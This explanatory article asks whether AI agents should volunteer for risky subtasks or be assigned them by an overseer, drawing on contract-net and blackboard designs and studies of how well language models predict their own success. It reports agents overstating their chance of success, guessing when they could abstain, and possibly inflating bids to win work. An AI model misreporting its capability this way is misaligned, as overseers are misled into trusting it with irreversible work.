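# Should AI agents volunteer for high-stakes subtasks or be assigned them by an overseer?

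## Two ways to place a subtask with an agent

An AI agent is a program, today usually built around a large language model, that pursues a goal by taking actions such as running commands, editing files and querying databases. Developers increasingly split one job into subtasks and give them to several agents. An agent can volunteer for a subtask because it judges itself able to do the work (self-nomination), or an overseer can pick an agent without waiting for a volunteer (external assignment). The overseer is whoever has the authority to hand out the work. It may be a person or an orchestrator, which is an AI agent that splits up the job, assigns the subtasks and combines the results. For most subtasks, the choice between self-nomination and external assignment matters little because someone can redo failed work. It matters when a failure would do serious damage or be permanent.

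Suppose a team of agents is moving a company's payment system to new software. One subtask converts the payment records in the live database to a new format and irreversibly deletes the originals. Three agents could do it. Each reports a probability that it will succeed, called its stated confidence, and has a track record on 20 similar subtasks.

| Agent | Stated confidence | Track record | Success rate | Stated minus actual |
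|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 14 of 20 | 70% | +25 points |
| B | 85% | 18 of 20 | 90% | −5 points |
| C | 60% | 12 of 20 | 60% | 0 |

Choosing the most confident volunteer gives the job to A, while an overseer who goes by the records picks B. The overseer's choice isn't necessarily better, because A's 14 out of 20 comes from similar subtasks, and A may have noticed something that makes this one easier. Alternatively, A may put 95% on everything. Twenty attempts are also weak evidence of which agent is more reliable. A conventional 95% interval for A's underlying success rate runs from about 48% to 85%, and for B's from about 70% to 97%, so the two overlap.

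"Volunteer or assign" also combines four questions that can have separate answers. The first is who supplies the information about fitness. The 95% comes from A, while the 14 out of 20 comes from a log that somebody else kept. The second is who decides, since A can volunteer and the overseer can still turn it down. The third is who may decline. C, at 60%, might do better to stay out (abstention), and a design can permit or forbid that. The fourth is who answers for the result if the payment records are gone on Monday morning. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, includes this last question in delegation, because handing over a task also means assigning authority and responsibility, and so settling who is accountable for the outcome.

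The answers can differ in practice. An overseer who relies only on the agents' own estimates will choose A, even though the system looks like assignment from the outside. Agents that decide among themselves by comparing published records will choose B, even though nobody assigned the subtask. In pure volunteering, the agent rates itself and alone decides whether to take the subtask. In pure assignment, the overseer relies on its own information and picks an agent that cannot refuse. These are the two ends of a range, and the two classical designs for sharing out work among programs fall between them.

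### The Contract Net Protocol

*The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) describes a way for networked computers to share the parts of a problem. Smith's worked example is a network of sensors and processors that maintains a map of vehicle traffic over a large area. Each task has a manager, which places the task, monitors it and processes the result, and a contractor, which carries it out. Any computer in the network (a node) can take either role, and a contractor can split its task and become the manager of the pieces. Placing a task takes four steps.

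1. Announcement. The manager broadcasts a short description of the task, the conditions a bidder must meet, the information a bid must contain, and a deadline.
2. Bid. Each node checks whether it meets the conditions and ranks the task against the others on offer. An idle node can then bid on the one it ranks highest.
3. Award. The manager ranks the bids as they come in. If one is satisfactory, the manager awards the contract at once. Otherwise it waits, and at the deadline it can take the best bid it has, announce the task again, or wait longer.
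4. Report. The contractor sends back interim or final results. The manager can terminate the contract along the way.

In the traffic example, a node's bid gives its position and lists its sensors, which are facts it can look up, but includes no probability of success. A language-model agent's bid is typically a stated confidence, sometimes with a price attached. That confidence is a judgement, which is much easier to get wrong than a list of sensors.

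The example also shows a reason to have a manager. A sensor node prefers the nearest manager because communicating over a shorter distance uses fewer resources. A manager tries to select a mix of sensor types, spread well over its area. Whether the network needs a given node therefore depends on which others have bid, and the node can't see those bids.

Contractors can choose not to bid, but bids are binding, so a node that wins two contracts has to queue them. A lack of bids could have several causes, so Smith added replies that let a node report that it is busy, is ineligible, or ranked the task too low. The manager should loosen the conditions if the only replies are "ineligible" and try again later if nodes are busy.

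The protocol also allows both direct assignment and volunteering. A manager that has already identified the node it needs can skip the announcement and send that node a directed award, which the node may refuse with reasons. On a heavily loaded network, an idle node instead broadcasts its availability and capabilities, and a manager with a suitable task sends it an award. Smith calls the idle node a "volunteer", but the manager still checks it against the task's requirements before making the award. No node controls the whole network, but each task has one manager, which decides the award.

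When a contractor fails, the manager detects the failure and announces the task again. This works only if the task can still be done. A failed change to the payment database might leave no old records to convert.

### Blackboard systems

In a blackboard system, specialist programs watch a shared workspace and offer to act when something they can use appears there. *The Blackboard Model of Problem Solving and the Evolution of Blackboard Architectures* (Nii, 1986) identifies the first blackboard system as Hearsay-II, a speech-understanding system that was developed between 1971 and 1976. *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System* (Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, 1980) describes how it interpreted spoken questions about a collection of computer science abstracts, within a vocabulary of 1,011 words.

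Each specialist in Hearsay-II consists of a condition and an action. One specialist turns segments of sound into candidate syllables, another turns syllables into candidate words, and others build phrases. They never call each other directly. When one writes a new guess on the blackboard, a monitor program triggers the condition checks of the specialists that deal with that kind of guess. A specialist whose condition holds places a request to act in a queue, along with a record of what triggered it and what it would probably change. A scheduler computes a priority for every waiting request and runs the one with the highest priority, and then the cycle repeats.

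The specialists nominate themselves, and the scheduler decides the order in which they act. Erman and colleagues tested what the scheduler contributed by removing its ordering, so that every specialist whose condition held acted in each round. In this system, letting every volunteer act raised the word-level error rate from 29% to 48% and more than doubled the processing time.

But the scheduler depended heavily on its ratings. Every guess on the blackboard carried a credibility score, and the scores for single words were poor. The correct word ranked about 4.5 on average when 20 or so wrong words competed for the same stretch of speech. Using these scores to choose the next step did harm, so the designers switched the lower levels to a fixed order of processing and left the scheduler to choose only among word sequences and phrases, where the ratings were reliable enough. An overseer who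 ranks agents by stated confidence faces a similar difficulty, although the agents are rating their own ability rather than guesses about speech. Han and Zhang (2025), in *Exploring Advanced LLM Multi-Agent Systems Based on Blackboard Architecture*, kept the same division of labour in a blackboard built from language models, where a control unit still selects which agents act.

### What makes a subtask high-stakes

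A wrong guess in Hearsay-II usually wasted some computing time, and a better guess could replace it. A high-stakes subtask is one where failure does much more harm than success does good, often because nobody can undo the effects. Tomašev and colleagues list eleven characteristics of a delegated task, and three of them matter most here.

Criticality is how much the task matters and how severe the consequences of failure are. Reversibility is how far someone can undo the task's effects. For example, deleting a database is irreversible, while flagging a database entry is reversible. Verifiability is how little effort and expense it takes to check the outcome. It is high for a mathematical proof or code with good tests and low for open-ended research.

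The payment database is critical and the change is irreversible. Counting the records before and after is easy, but an error in how the new format stores partial refunds might not surface until a customer asks for one. The timing of the check matters as much as the effort it takes, because even a perfect test can't prevent damage if it runs after the old records are gone. Tomašev and colleagues recommend splitting any subtask whose result is too hard to verify until the pieces are checkable. Here that might mean a full rehearsal on a copy of the database, which anyone can inspect and repeat, followed by a much smaller irreversible step.

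They would also tie an agent's permissions to the level of risk. For routine, reversible work, an agent can hold standing permissions, earned for instance through a high enough reputation score. In high-stakes domains, it would get access only for the duration of the task and, where appropriate, only after a person approves. A reversible failure can trigger automatic reassignment, while a failure in an irreversible and critical task must lead to immediate termination or be escalated to a human.

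The same paper, however, favours bidding as the way to find an agent. It argues that a central registry of agents, with their skills and past completion rates, is unlikely to scale, and that agents should instead submit competitive bids in markets where the delegator checks their credentials. The framework thus combines volunteers with a strong overseer. The paper supports this design by argument and reports no experiment comparing it with alternatives.

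### Calibration and discrimination

Whoever decides about the database has to interpret A's 95%. Such a number can be informative in two ways that are easily confused. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the actual success rate. If an agent is well calibrated, about 80% of the subtasks it rates at 80% succeed. Discrimination is the ability to give higher numbers to the subtasks that will succeed than to those that will fail, even if the numbers are too high or too low overall.

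Take ten subtasks, of which seven succeed and three fail, and three imaginary agents, D, E and F, that happen to have exactly this record. D states 70% every time. E states 95% on each of the seven successes and 85% on each of the three failures. F states 100% on five subtasks, all of which succeed, and 40% on the other five, of which two succeed. Researchers score such forecasts with three common measures:

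- AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is how often a randomly drawn success carries a higher confidence than a randomly drawn failure, where 0.5 is no better than a coin flip and 1 is perfect.
- Expected calibration error (ECE) groups forecasts of similar confidence and averages the gap between stated confidence and actual success rate, so 0 is best.
- The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for success and 0 for failure, and again lower is better.

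| Agent | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| D (always 70%) | 0.50 | 0 | 0.21 |
| E (95% or 85%) | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| F (100% or 40%) | 0.86 | 0 | 0.12 |

D is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help tell one subtask from another. E sorts the subtasks perfectly but is badly overconfident, with a mean stated confidence of 92% against a success rate of 70%. Their Brier scores are almost equal. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) gives the decomposition that explains why. The Brier score equals a calibration penalty, minus a credit for separating easy cases from hard ones, plus a term fixed by the base rate (here 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21). D has no penalty and no credit. E has a penalty of about 0.22 and a credit of 0.21, which nearly cancel. F has no penalty and a credit of 0.09.

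ECE also needs some care because it depends on how the forecasts are grouped. Putting E's forecasts of 85 and 95 in one group lowers its ECE from 0.29 to 0.22, even though the forecasts haven't changed.

An agent deciding whether to volunteer needs discrimination, while an overseer comparing A's 95% with B's 85% needs calibration, so that the two numbers mean the same thing. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) points out that AUROC stays the same if a model adds an equal number of points to every confidence it states. That inflation could win the model the subtask when an overseer compares bids.

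An overseer with enough of E's history can correct for its poor calibration by learning to treat 85% as a warning, and some auction designs correct bids in a similar way. This kind of correction doesn't help with D, because its 70% only repeats what its track record already shows.

The agent's confidence estimate also has to cover the whole subtask, because multiplying its confidence in each step can give the wrong answer. Lin and colleagues give an example in which two steps each succeed half the time and the agent correctly puts 50% on each. The product is 25%, but the chance that both succeed is 50% if the steps always succeed or fail together, and zero if one succeeds exactly when the other fails. An agent that is well calibrated on every step of a database migration may therefore still have no usable estimate for the whole migration.

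Discrimination looks like the harder of the two properties to achieve. According to *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026), AUROC for language models on realistic factual questions clusters between 0.70 and 0.85. In a simulation with an AUROC of 0.71, cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% by withholding low-confidence answers meant discarding 52% of the correct ones. If agents judged subtasks no better than that, an agent that volunteered only when confident enough to meet a 5% error target would pass up about half of the work it could have done.

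An agent's calibration can improve without the agent becoming much better at telling its successes from its failures. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes an agent, built on a small 7-billion-parameter model, that succeeded on only 5.7% of its steps. Training lowered its mean confidence from 47.5% to between 8% and 16%, depending on the reward, so much of the improvement in ECE and Brier score came from the agent learning that it usually fails. AUROC early in a task rose by 0.05 to 0.10, which means the agent did get better at distinguishing success from failure, but by far less than the fall in confidence would suggest.

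## How well agents predict their own success

An agent's offer to take on a subtask is only as reliable as its forecast of its own success. Kadavath and colleagues (2022) tested whether language models could predict which questions they would answer correctly. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) extended this to whether agents could predict their success at fixing a bug through a series of file edits, commands and test runs.

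An agent can estimate its chance of success before it starts, while it works or after it finishes. When it decides whether to volunteer, it has only the first estimate. The later ones matter to whoever must decide whether to stop the work or accept the result. The main studies of all three kinds of estimate tested models older than the leading ones of late 2026, so each figure needs to be read alongside the name of the model tested. None of these studies made agents compete for work, so the errors below arose without any incentive to inflate a bid.

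### Estimates before the work

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families how likely they were to solve each task in BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 short Python programming tasks. They warned the models that a later failure would have severe consequences. In a separate run, each model wrote the code.

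Every model in the study overestimated its success rate, although most could tell solvable tasks from unsolvable ones better than chance. More capable models weren't generally better at predicting their own success. Only Claude models became steadily less overconfident as they became more capable, and most of them were still worse at telling solvable tasks from unsolvable ones (measured by AUROC) than several Llama and GPT models. The newest models tested were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

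The researchers switched off extended reasoning for this test because a model could otherwise have solved the whole task in hidden text before giving what was meant to be an advance estimate. An agent deciding whether to volunteer could usually reason first, so the results may understate how well such an agent could predict its own success.

*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) tested agents on longer command-line jobs, such as configuring systems and repairing code repositories. It compared three open-weight models: GLM-5.2, with 744 billion parameters, and Qwen3.5-9B and Tmax-9B, with 9 billion each. Tmax-9B is Qwen3.5-9B with further training for this kind of work. Each model read only the task description and gave five estimates, which the researchers averaged. They measured actual success over 32 attempts at each of the 100 tasks in TBLite and the 89 harder tasks in Terminal-Bench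 2.1. The predicted rates in the table are the measured success rates plus the reported overconfidence.

| Model | TBLite: predicted | TBLite: actual | Terminal-Bench 2.1: predicted | Terminal-Bench 2.1: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 86% | 73% | 77% | 62% |
| Tmax-9B | 77% | 55% | 56% | 32% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 80% | 42% | 63% | 22% |

Overconfidence ranged from 13 to 41 points and was highest in Qwen3.5-9B, the weakest of the three models. Size alone can't explain this, since Tmax-9B is just as small. An overseer who compared average predictions would choose Qwen3.5-9B over Tmax-9B on both benchmarks, even though Tmax-9B performed better on both.

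Two agents can state the same confidence on a task and have very different success rates. On a task involving token authentication, Qwen3.5-9B and GLM-5.2 both predicted an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. On another task, Qwen3.5-9B predicted 18% and succeeded once in 32 attempts, while GLM-5.2 predicted 96% and succeeded 29 times. An overseer who saw only these four predictions couldn't have told that Qwen3.5-9B's 88% was the one that was far off.

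Kaddour and colleagues found still larger gaps on 100 random tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of changes to real software projects that typically touch about four files. Before one copy of a model began a task, another copy estimated the chance of success. The second copy could read the project's files but couldn't run any code. GPT-5.2-Codex predicted about 70% success and achieved 35%. Claude Opus 4.5 predicted 64% and achieved 27%. Gemini 3 Pro predicted 99% on average and achieved 22%, so its estimates left almost no room to rank one task above another.

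Consulting several models didn't solve the problem. Kaddour and colleagues converted each advance estimate into a forecast of success or failure, using 50% as the cutoff. The three models agreed on 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those agreements were correct. The figure is low partly because Gemini 3 Pro solved no more than 22 of the 100 tasks. If an agreement counts as correct only when all three forecasts come true, a shared forecast of success could be right on at most those 22. Even so, three models confidently volunteering for a subtask is much weaker evidence that they will succeed than three independent opinions would be.

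### Learning from failure

An agent that volunteers for tasks ought to become more cautious after failing at similar work. Barkan and colleagues tested whether models do this by offering each one nine consecutive contracts, each for one BigCodeBench task. The model stated its probability of success, then accepted or declined. Correct code earned $1, incorrect code cost $1, and declining cost nothing. The researchers kept earlier contracts and their results in the conversation and instructed the model to treat a past failure on an accepted contract as a sign of overconfidence.

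The researchers gave every contract a 50% chance of being solvable by drawing on 271 tasks that all the original models had solved and 193 that all of them had failed. Nine contracts allow 2⁹ = 512 patterns of solvable and unsolvable tasks, and each model went through every pattern once. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out later, received a slightly adjusted set of tasks.

This design left out the other 676 tasks, which some models could solve and others couldn't, even though the choice of agent matters most for those tasks. The experiment therefore tested whether a model could tell tasks that every model could solve from tasks that none could. That is probably easier than judging whether it is the right agent for a task that only some models can solve.

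With equal numbers of solvable and unsolvable tasks, the average profit per contract is

½ × (share of solvable tasks accepted) − ½ × (share of unsolvable tasks accepted).

A model that accepts every contract, declines every contract or decides by coin flip earns nothing on average. One that predicts perfectly which tasks it can solve earns 50 cents per contract, and one that accepts 70% of the solvable tasks and 30% of the unsolvable ones earns 20 cents.

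Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to decline some offers, accepting roughly half by the fifth contract, and its profit rose. GPT-4.1 received the same kind of evidence but barely changed, so its profit stayed near zero. The Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 improved the most. More capable models tended to learn better, but Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model.

The successful learners gained mainly by accepting fewer contracts, since their AUROC rose only slightly. Declining at random would not have helped, so they must already have had some ability to tell tasks they would complete from tasks they would fail, but they had accepted too many contracts to benefit from it. The imaginary agent E is an extreme case. It estimates its chance of success at 95% before its successes and 85% before its failures, so it takes every task if its threshold is 50% and makes no mistakes if its threshold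 is 90%.

Sonnet 3.5's stated probabilities fell much less than its acceptance rate. An overseer who collected only the probabilities would have missed most of what the model had learned. This is a reason to let agents decline as well as bid. No model fully corrected its estimates. After nine contracts with a 50% failure rate, every model still predicted, on average, that it would succeed more than half the time.

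To test whether the models made poor choices because their estimates were wrong or because they ignored them, Barkan and colleagues grouped the decisions by the profit a model had made so far. For each level of profit *w*, they looked for the threshold *p*(*w*) that best separated accepted contracts from declined ones. These thresholds reproduced nearly all of the decisions, so the models acted on their stated estimates fairly consistently.

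The researchers then worked out how much each model appeared to value money. A decision-maker at its threshold should be indifferent between accepting and declining, which gives

*p*(*w*) × *u*(*w* + 1) + (1 − *p*(*w*)) × *u*(*w* − 1) = *u*(*w*),

where *u* is the value the model places on a given profit. Suppose a model with no profit yet accepts only above 80%. Setting *u*(0) = 0 and *u*(1) = 1 gives *u*(−1) = −4, so losing a dollar counts four times as much as gaining one. For every model, the calculated value increased with profit, and Barkan and colleagues concluded that the decisions were approximately rational given the estimates.

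That last check is weaker than it looks, because the equation produces a value that increases with profit for any threshold strictly between 0% and 100%. The case for rationality therefore depends on how consistently the models kept to their thresholds. The format may have encouraged this consistency, because the model wrote its decision immediately after its probability, on the same line.

Overconfidence still seems to explain why the models accepted contracts they couldn't fulfill. When the reward for success equals the penalty for failure, a contract is profitable on average if the true chance of success is above 50%. The models were risk averse and required a higher estimated chance than that, which should have protected them against some overconfidence. But their estimates were so high that they still accepted many tasks they couldn't solve.

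### Estimates during the work

An agent learns more about a subtask once it has started, so Barkan and colleagues expected its forecast to improve. They tested this on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent fixes a reported problem in an existing software project. After each action, up to a limit of 70, they asked the agent for a new estimate of its chance of success. They told the agent that accurate estimates mattered more than success. The tests covered ten set-ups, five with OpenAI models and five with Claude models.

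All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they would eventually solve, which at first improved their AUROC. It then rose more slowly on tasks they would fail, and in the later steps their AUROC fell below its starting level. Most of the OpenAI models became better at telling success from failure, but only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the test, substantially reduced its overconfidence. Models with extended reasoning did no better than the others, and sometimes worse.

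Kaddour and colleagues found that confidence changed in the opposite direction. They showed a second copy of the model the unfinished work at three points and asked for an estimate each time.

| Model | After 25% of the steps | After 50% | After 75% | Actual success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 67% | 63% | 47% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 80% | 67% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 58% | 37% | 17% | 27% |

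Confidence fell on both successful and failed attempts, and the two averages stayed within five points of each other. For Claude Opus 4.5, confidence fell more on the successes (46 points) than on the failures (38 points). An overseer who stopped its work whenever confidence fell sharply would have stopped attempts that would have succeeded along with those that would have failed.

Between the first and last checks, GPT-5.2-Codex's overconfidence fell from 32 points to 12, but its AUROC stayed at 0.53, close to chance. Gemini 3 Pro's AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64, but that result is based on only 22 successes.

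The opposite trends in the two studies may come from who gave the estimate. Barkan and colleagues asked the agent doing the work, while Kaddour and colleagues asked an observer instructed to look for signs of confusion. The models and tasks also differed, so it's unclear which difference mattered.

Estimates made during the work are also hard to interpret. A confidence score can be right because the task is easy, because this attempt is going well, or because the attempt has lasted a certain time. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* examines this problem using recorded runs from three simulated environments. A predictor given only the step number and the length of the agent's output reached an AUROC between 0.79 and 0.86, matching or beating the trained agent's own confidence in two of the three environments.

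With these effects separated, the small trained agent described there recognised from its first step which tasks it would fail, but it was much less able to tell a successful attempt from a failed one at the same task. This is fairly good news for volunteering, because the agent has to judge the task before attempting it. An agent halfway through an irreversible change needs to judge whether its current attempt will succeed, and training improved that ability less.

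### Judging finished work

Seeing the finished work didn't make estimates more reliable. Kaddour and colleagues gave a fresh copy of the model the completed code change and asked how likely it was to be correct. They then repeated the test, telling the model to look for bugs before answering. The table gives the mean estimate and the AUROC, with 95% intervals in brackets where the researchers reported them.

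| Model (actual success) | Before the work | After the work | After, looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex (35%) | 70%; 0.62 (0.50–0.75) | 73%; 0.58 (0.46–0.70) | 61%; 0.55 (0.42–0.68) |
| Gemini 3 Pro (22%) | 99%; 0.53 | 77%; 0.51 | 62%; 0.57 (0.43–0.70) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (27%) | 64%; 0.64 (0.49–0.78) | 61%; 0.55 (0.42–0.67) | 47%; 0.64 (0.51–0.76) |

For all three models, predictions made before the work had a slightly higher AUROC than those made after an ordinary review, even though the reviewer had more information. This consistency is only suggestive, because the intervals are far too wide to establish a difference for any one model, and most include 0.5, the AUROC expected from chance.

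One possible explanation is that plausible code reassures the reviewer. In a task for the web browser qutebrowser, the estimated chance of success was 45% before the attempt, because the agent would need to know the exact name of a setting in another program. The estimate rose to 82% once the reviewer saw code that looked sensible, but the code failed.

Looking for bugs lowered every model's estimates. In a task for the website Open Library, an ordinary reviewer gave a one-line fix an 85% chance of success. The bug-hunting reviewer found that another part of the program would still leave out the new field, and gave the fix a 25% chance. The fix failed. Looking for bugs raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52 per task.

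For GPT-5.2-Codex, the bug-hunting instructions reduced confidence almost equally on correct work (11 points) and incorrect work (12 points). A standard statistical correction of the ordinary estimates would have improved calibration more. Claude Opus 4.5's confidence fell 8 points on correct work and 16 on incorrect work, and Gemini 3 Pro's fell 5 and 18. Those differences suggest that the two models were detecting errors, but neither difference was statistically significant.

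The instructions also reduced false agreement between the models. The three agreed on only 44% of tasks, and 38% of those agreements were correct, which is about 17 correct agreements per 100 tasks, compared with about 11 for the advance estimates. The two sets of estimates differed in timing as well as instructions, so looking for bugs may not explain all of the improvement.

A judge from a different model family might do better, since any bias towards its own style of work would not apply. Kaddour and colleagues tested this on 25 tasks, with GPT and Gemini as the judges.

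| Code written by | Judge | Mean estimate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | GPT | 74% | 0.55 |
| GPT | Gemini | 91% | 0.55 |
| Gemini | Gemini | 72% | 0.57 |
| Gemini | GPT | 51% | 0.39 |

The outside judge was no better at separating good code from bad in either case. GPT and Gemini both rated GPT's code above Gemini's, by 23 and 19 points respectively, so GPT's preference for its own code may not be favouritism. Part of both preferences may be deserved, since GPT solved more of the full set of 100 tasks. The test used only 25 tasks and had no Claude judge, so it can rule out very little.

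A more capable judge may help even when one that is just different doesn't. Suvarna and colleagues collected 32 attempts by Qwen3.5-9B at each TBLite task and asked each model to score them from the logs. A random choice among the attempts would succeed 42% of the time, and a perfect choice 85%. The attempt that Qwen3.5-9B scored highest succeeded 54% of the time, and the one that GLM-5.2 scored highest succeeded 65% of the time. GLM-5.2 also judged Tmax-9B's attempts and its own better than both small models did. However, picking the best of many attempts is harder for irreversible work, such as deleting a live database, because a team can't undo the failed attempts.

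### Comparing self-estimates with a track record

An overseer could ignore the agent's own forecasts and use its past success rate as the forecast for every subtask. The overseer's Brier score, where lower is better, would then be *r* × (1 − *r*), the same as for the imaginary agent D, which always stated its true success rate *r*. The middle column of this table applies that formula to the success rates that Kaddour and colleagues measured on SWE-bench Pro and Suvarna and colleagues measured on TBLite. For comparison, the last column gives the model's own score, using the best of the methods that Kaddour and colleagues compared before and after the work.

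| Model | Constant forecast | Model's own estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.17 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Tmax-9B | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.24 | 0.40 |

All six models would have scored better if they had predicted their own average success rate every time. This comparison slightly favors the constant forecast, because an overseer would have to estimate that rate from earlier work. But an estimate that is off by ten percentage points adds only 0.01 to the score. That would cancel the constant forecast's advantage over GLM-5.2, but the other five models would still score much worse.

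An agent's own judgement could still help identify subtasks it should avoid, which a constant forecast can't do. But it helped little on SWE-bench Pro, where the estimates that Kaddour and colleagues collected before the work and in ordinary reviews had AUROCs of 0.51 to 0.64.

### Willingness to abstain

Some newer evidence concerns whether a model attempts an answer at all. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs a benchmark of factual questions on which a model can decline to answer without penalty. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reports that at the benchmark's launch in November 2025, all but three of the tested models were more likely to give a false answer than a correct one. In October 2026, the firm released a revised version that removed questions that had become too easy or were already public, so scores from the two versions aren't comparable (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

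The "hallucination rate" in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is in effect a guessing rate. It is the share of questions a model answers wrongly, instead of declining or answering in part, out of all those it fails to answer correctly. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) reported rates of 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort, and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, also at maximum effort.

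A high guessing rate doesn't mean a model is usually wrong. The benchmark's net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so readers can estimate what each model did with every 100 questions.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined or partly answered | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58 | 5 | 37 | 11% |
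| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 65 | 17 | 17 | 50% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79 | 12 | 9 | about 57% |

The figure for Claude Fable 5.2 could be anywhere from 51% to 63% because of rounding. That model has the most knowledge and skips the fewest questions. Its full answers are right about 87% of the time, compared with about 96% for Gemini 4 Argon, which gives full answers to only half of the questions. Claude Fable 5.2 is the more useful volunteer when mistakes do little harm, but Gemini 4 Argon's restraint may matter more than the extra knowledge when one mistake can outweigh many successes.

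Restraint also depends on how a model is run. Artificial Analysis measured a guessing rate of 4% for Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and 11% at high effort. Restraint doesn't require great ability either, since LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, guessed on only 8% of the questions it didn't get right.

These results cover much newer models than the coding studies, but they measure recall of facts. A model that reports that it can't recall a date may still accept a migration it can't complete. If this behavior carries over to practical work, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon would volunteer very differently on the same team, and an overseer would need to interpret each model's bids and decisions not to bid differently.

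## How much confidence a costly subtask requires

Whether an agent should take a chance on a subtask depends on what failure costs. Let *G* be the gain if the subtask succeeds, *L* the loss if it fails, and *V* the value of declining, all in the same units. An agent that succeeds with probability *p* can expect *pG* − (1 − *p*)*L* from taking the subtask. That is more than *V* only if

*p* > (*L* + *V*) / (*G* + *L*).

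The right-hand side is the break-even probability, or the bar. With *G* = 1 and *V* = 0, it is 50% when *L* = 1, 80% when *L* = 4 and 98% when *L* = 49. *Answer or Abstain* (Jiang, 2026) traces this kind of rule to Chow's 1957 and 1970 papers on classifiers that may decline to answer.

### The bar for the payment database

Suppose a failed conversion of the payment records does four times as much harm as a successful one does good. The table uses each agent's track record as its true chance of success, although 20 attempts are too few to establish that.

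| Loss from failure (*L*) | Bar | Value of A (70%) | Value of B (90%) | Value of C (60%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | +0.4 | +0.8 | +0.2 |
| 4 | 80% | −0.5 | +0.5 | −1.0 |
| 7 | 87.5% | −1.4 | +0.2 | −2.2 |
| 49 | 98% | −14.0 | −4.0 | −19.0 |

At *L* = 4, A and B state enough confidence to volunteer (95% and 85%), and C (60%) correctly does not volunteer. Choosing the most confident volunteer then means choosing A, which loses 0.5 on average, over B, which gains 0.5.

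A higher bar can make this worse. At *L* = 7, B's 85% falls just short, leaving A as the only volunteer even though B is still worth assigning. At *L* = 49, the bar correctly excludes both, but an agent that says 99% about everything would still be chosen. The loss from choosing A over B is 0.2 × (1 + *L*), which rises from 1 at *L* = 4 to 10 at *L* = 49.

The value of declining also depends on who else is available. If B will do the job whenever A steps aside, declining is worth 0.5 to the team, and the confidence A needs rises to (4 + 0.5)/5 = 90%, which is B's success rate. An overseer with both agents' records can calculate this, but A can't without knowing about B.

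### Whether models raise the bar with the stakes

The higher the stakes, the more confident an agent needs to be before it volunteers. Most models tested barely raise their threshold this way. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told models they would gain 1 point for a correct answer, lose a set number of points (from 0.1 to 100) for a wrong one, and lose nothing for declining. Even at the highest penalties, the models almost never declined.

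This seems to conflict with the finding by Barkan and colleagues that models act consistently on their own estimates. But every contract in that experiment paid or cost $1, so the experiment could show that a model kept to a threshold, but not that the threshold would move if failure became more expensive.

A developer can also state the confidence bar in the prompt, as Kalai and colleagues (2026) proposed. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested this on 12 versions of small open models, using short factual questions. At a bar of 75%, adding a line that allowed only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line, raising the bar from 50% to 90% changed abstention by less than one point. An overseer who saw only the 91% might have concluded that the models were weighing the stakes, when they were mostly responding to the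 wording. Larger models may do somewhat better. The four frontier models that Kalai and colleagues tested declined more often as the bar rose, though at 75% and 90% they scored worse than a model that declined everything.

Agents that use tools show a similar weakness. For *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 263 pairs of nearly identical tasks. The agent should carry out one task in each pair and hold back from the other, for example because a tool has failed or the instructions contradict each other. On average, 17 models got 81% of the tasks they should carry out right, and 59% of those they should hold back from. About half of the pairs involved changing something, such as sending an email or deleting a file, and the rest only asked for information. When the models should have held back, they refused 63% of the tasks that involved a change and 62% of the requests for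 information, so the prospect of a real effect made almost no difference.

Comparing an agent's stated confidence with a bar is simple arithmetic, so an overseer's program can do it instead of the agent. When Wang and colleagues applied the correct bar to the models' stated confidence, scores on a very hard exam improved for all ten models. At penalties of 10 or more, Gemini 3 Flash went from −0.52 to −0.17 and GPT-5-nano from −0.69 to almost zero, where zero is the score for declining every question. But none of the ten rose above zero, because their stated confidence was still too high.

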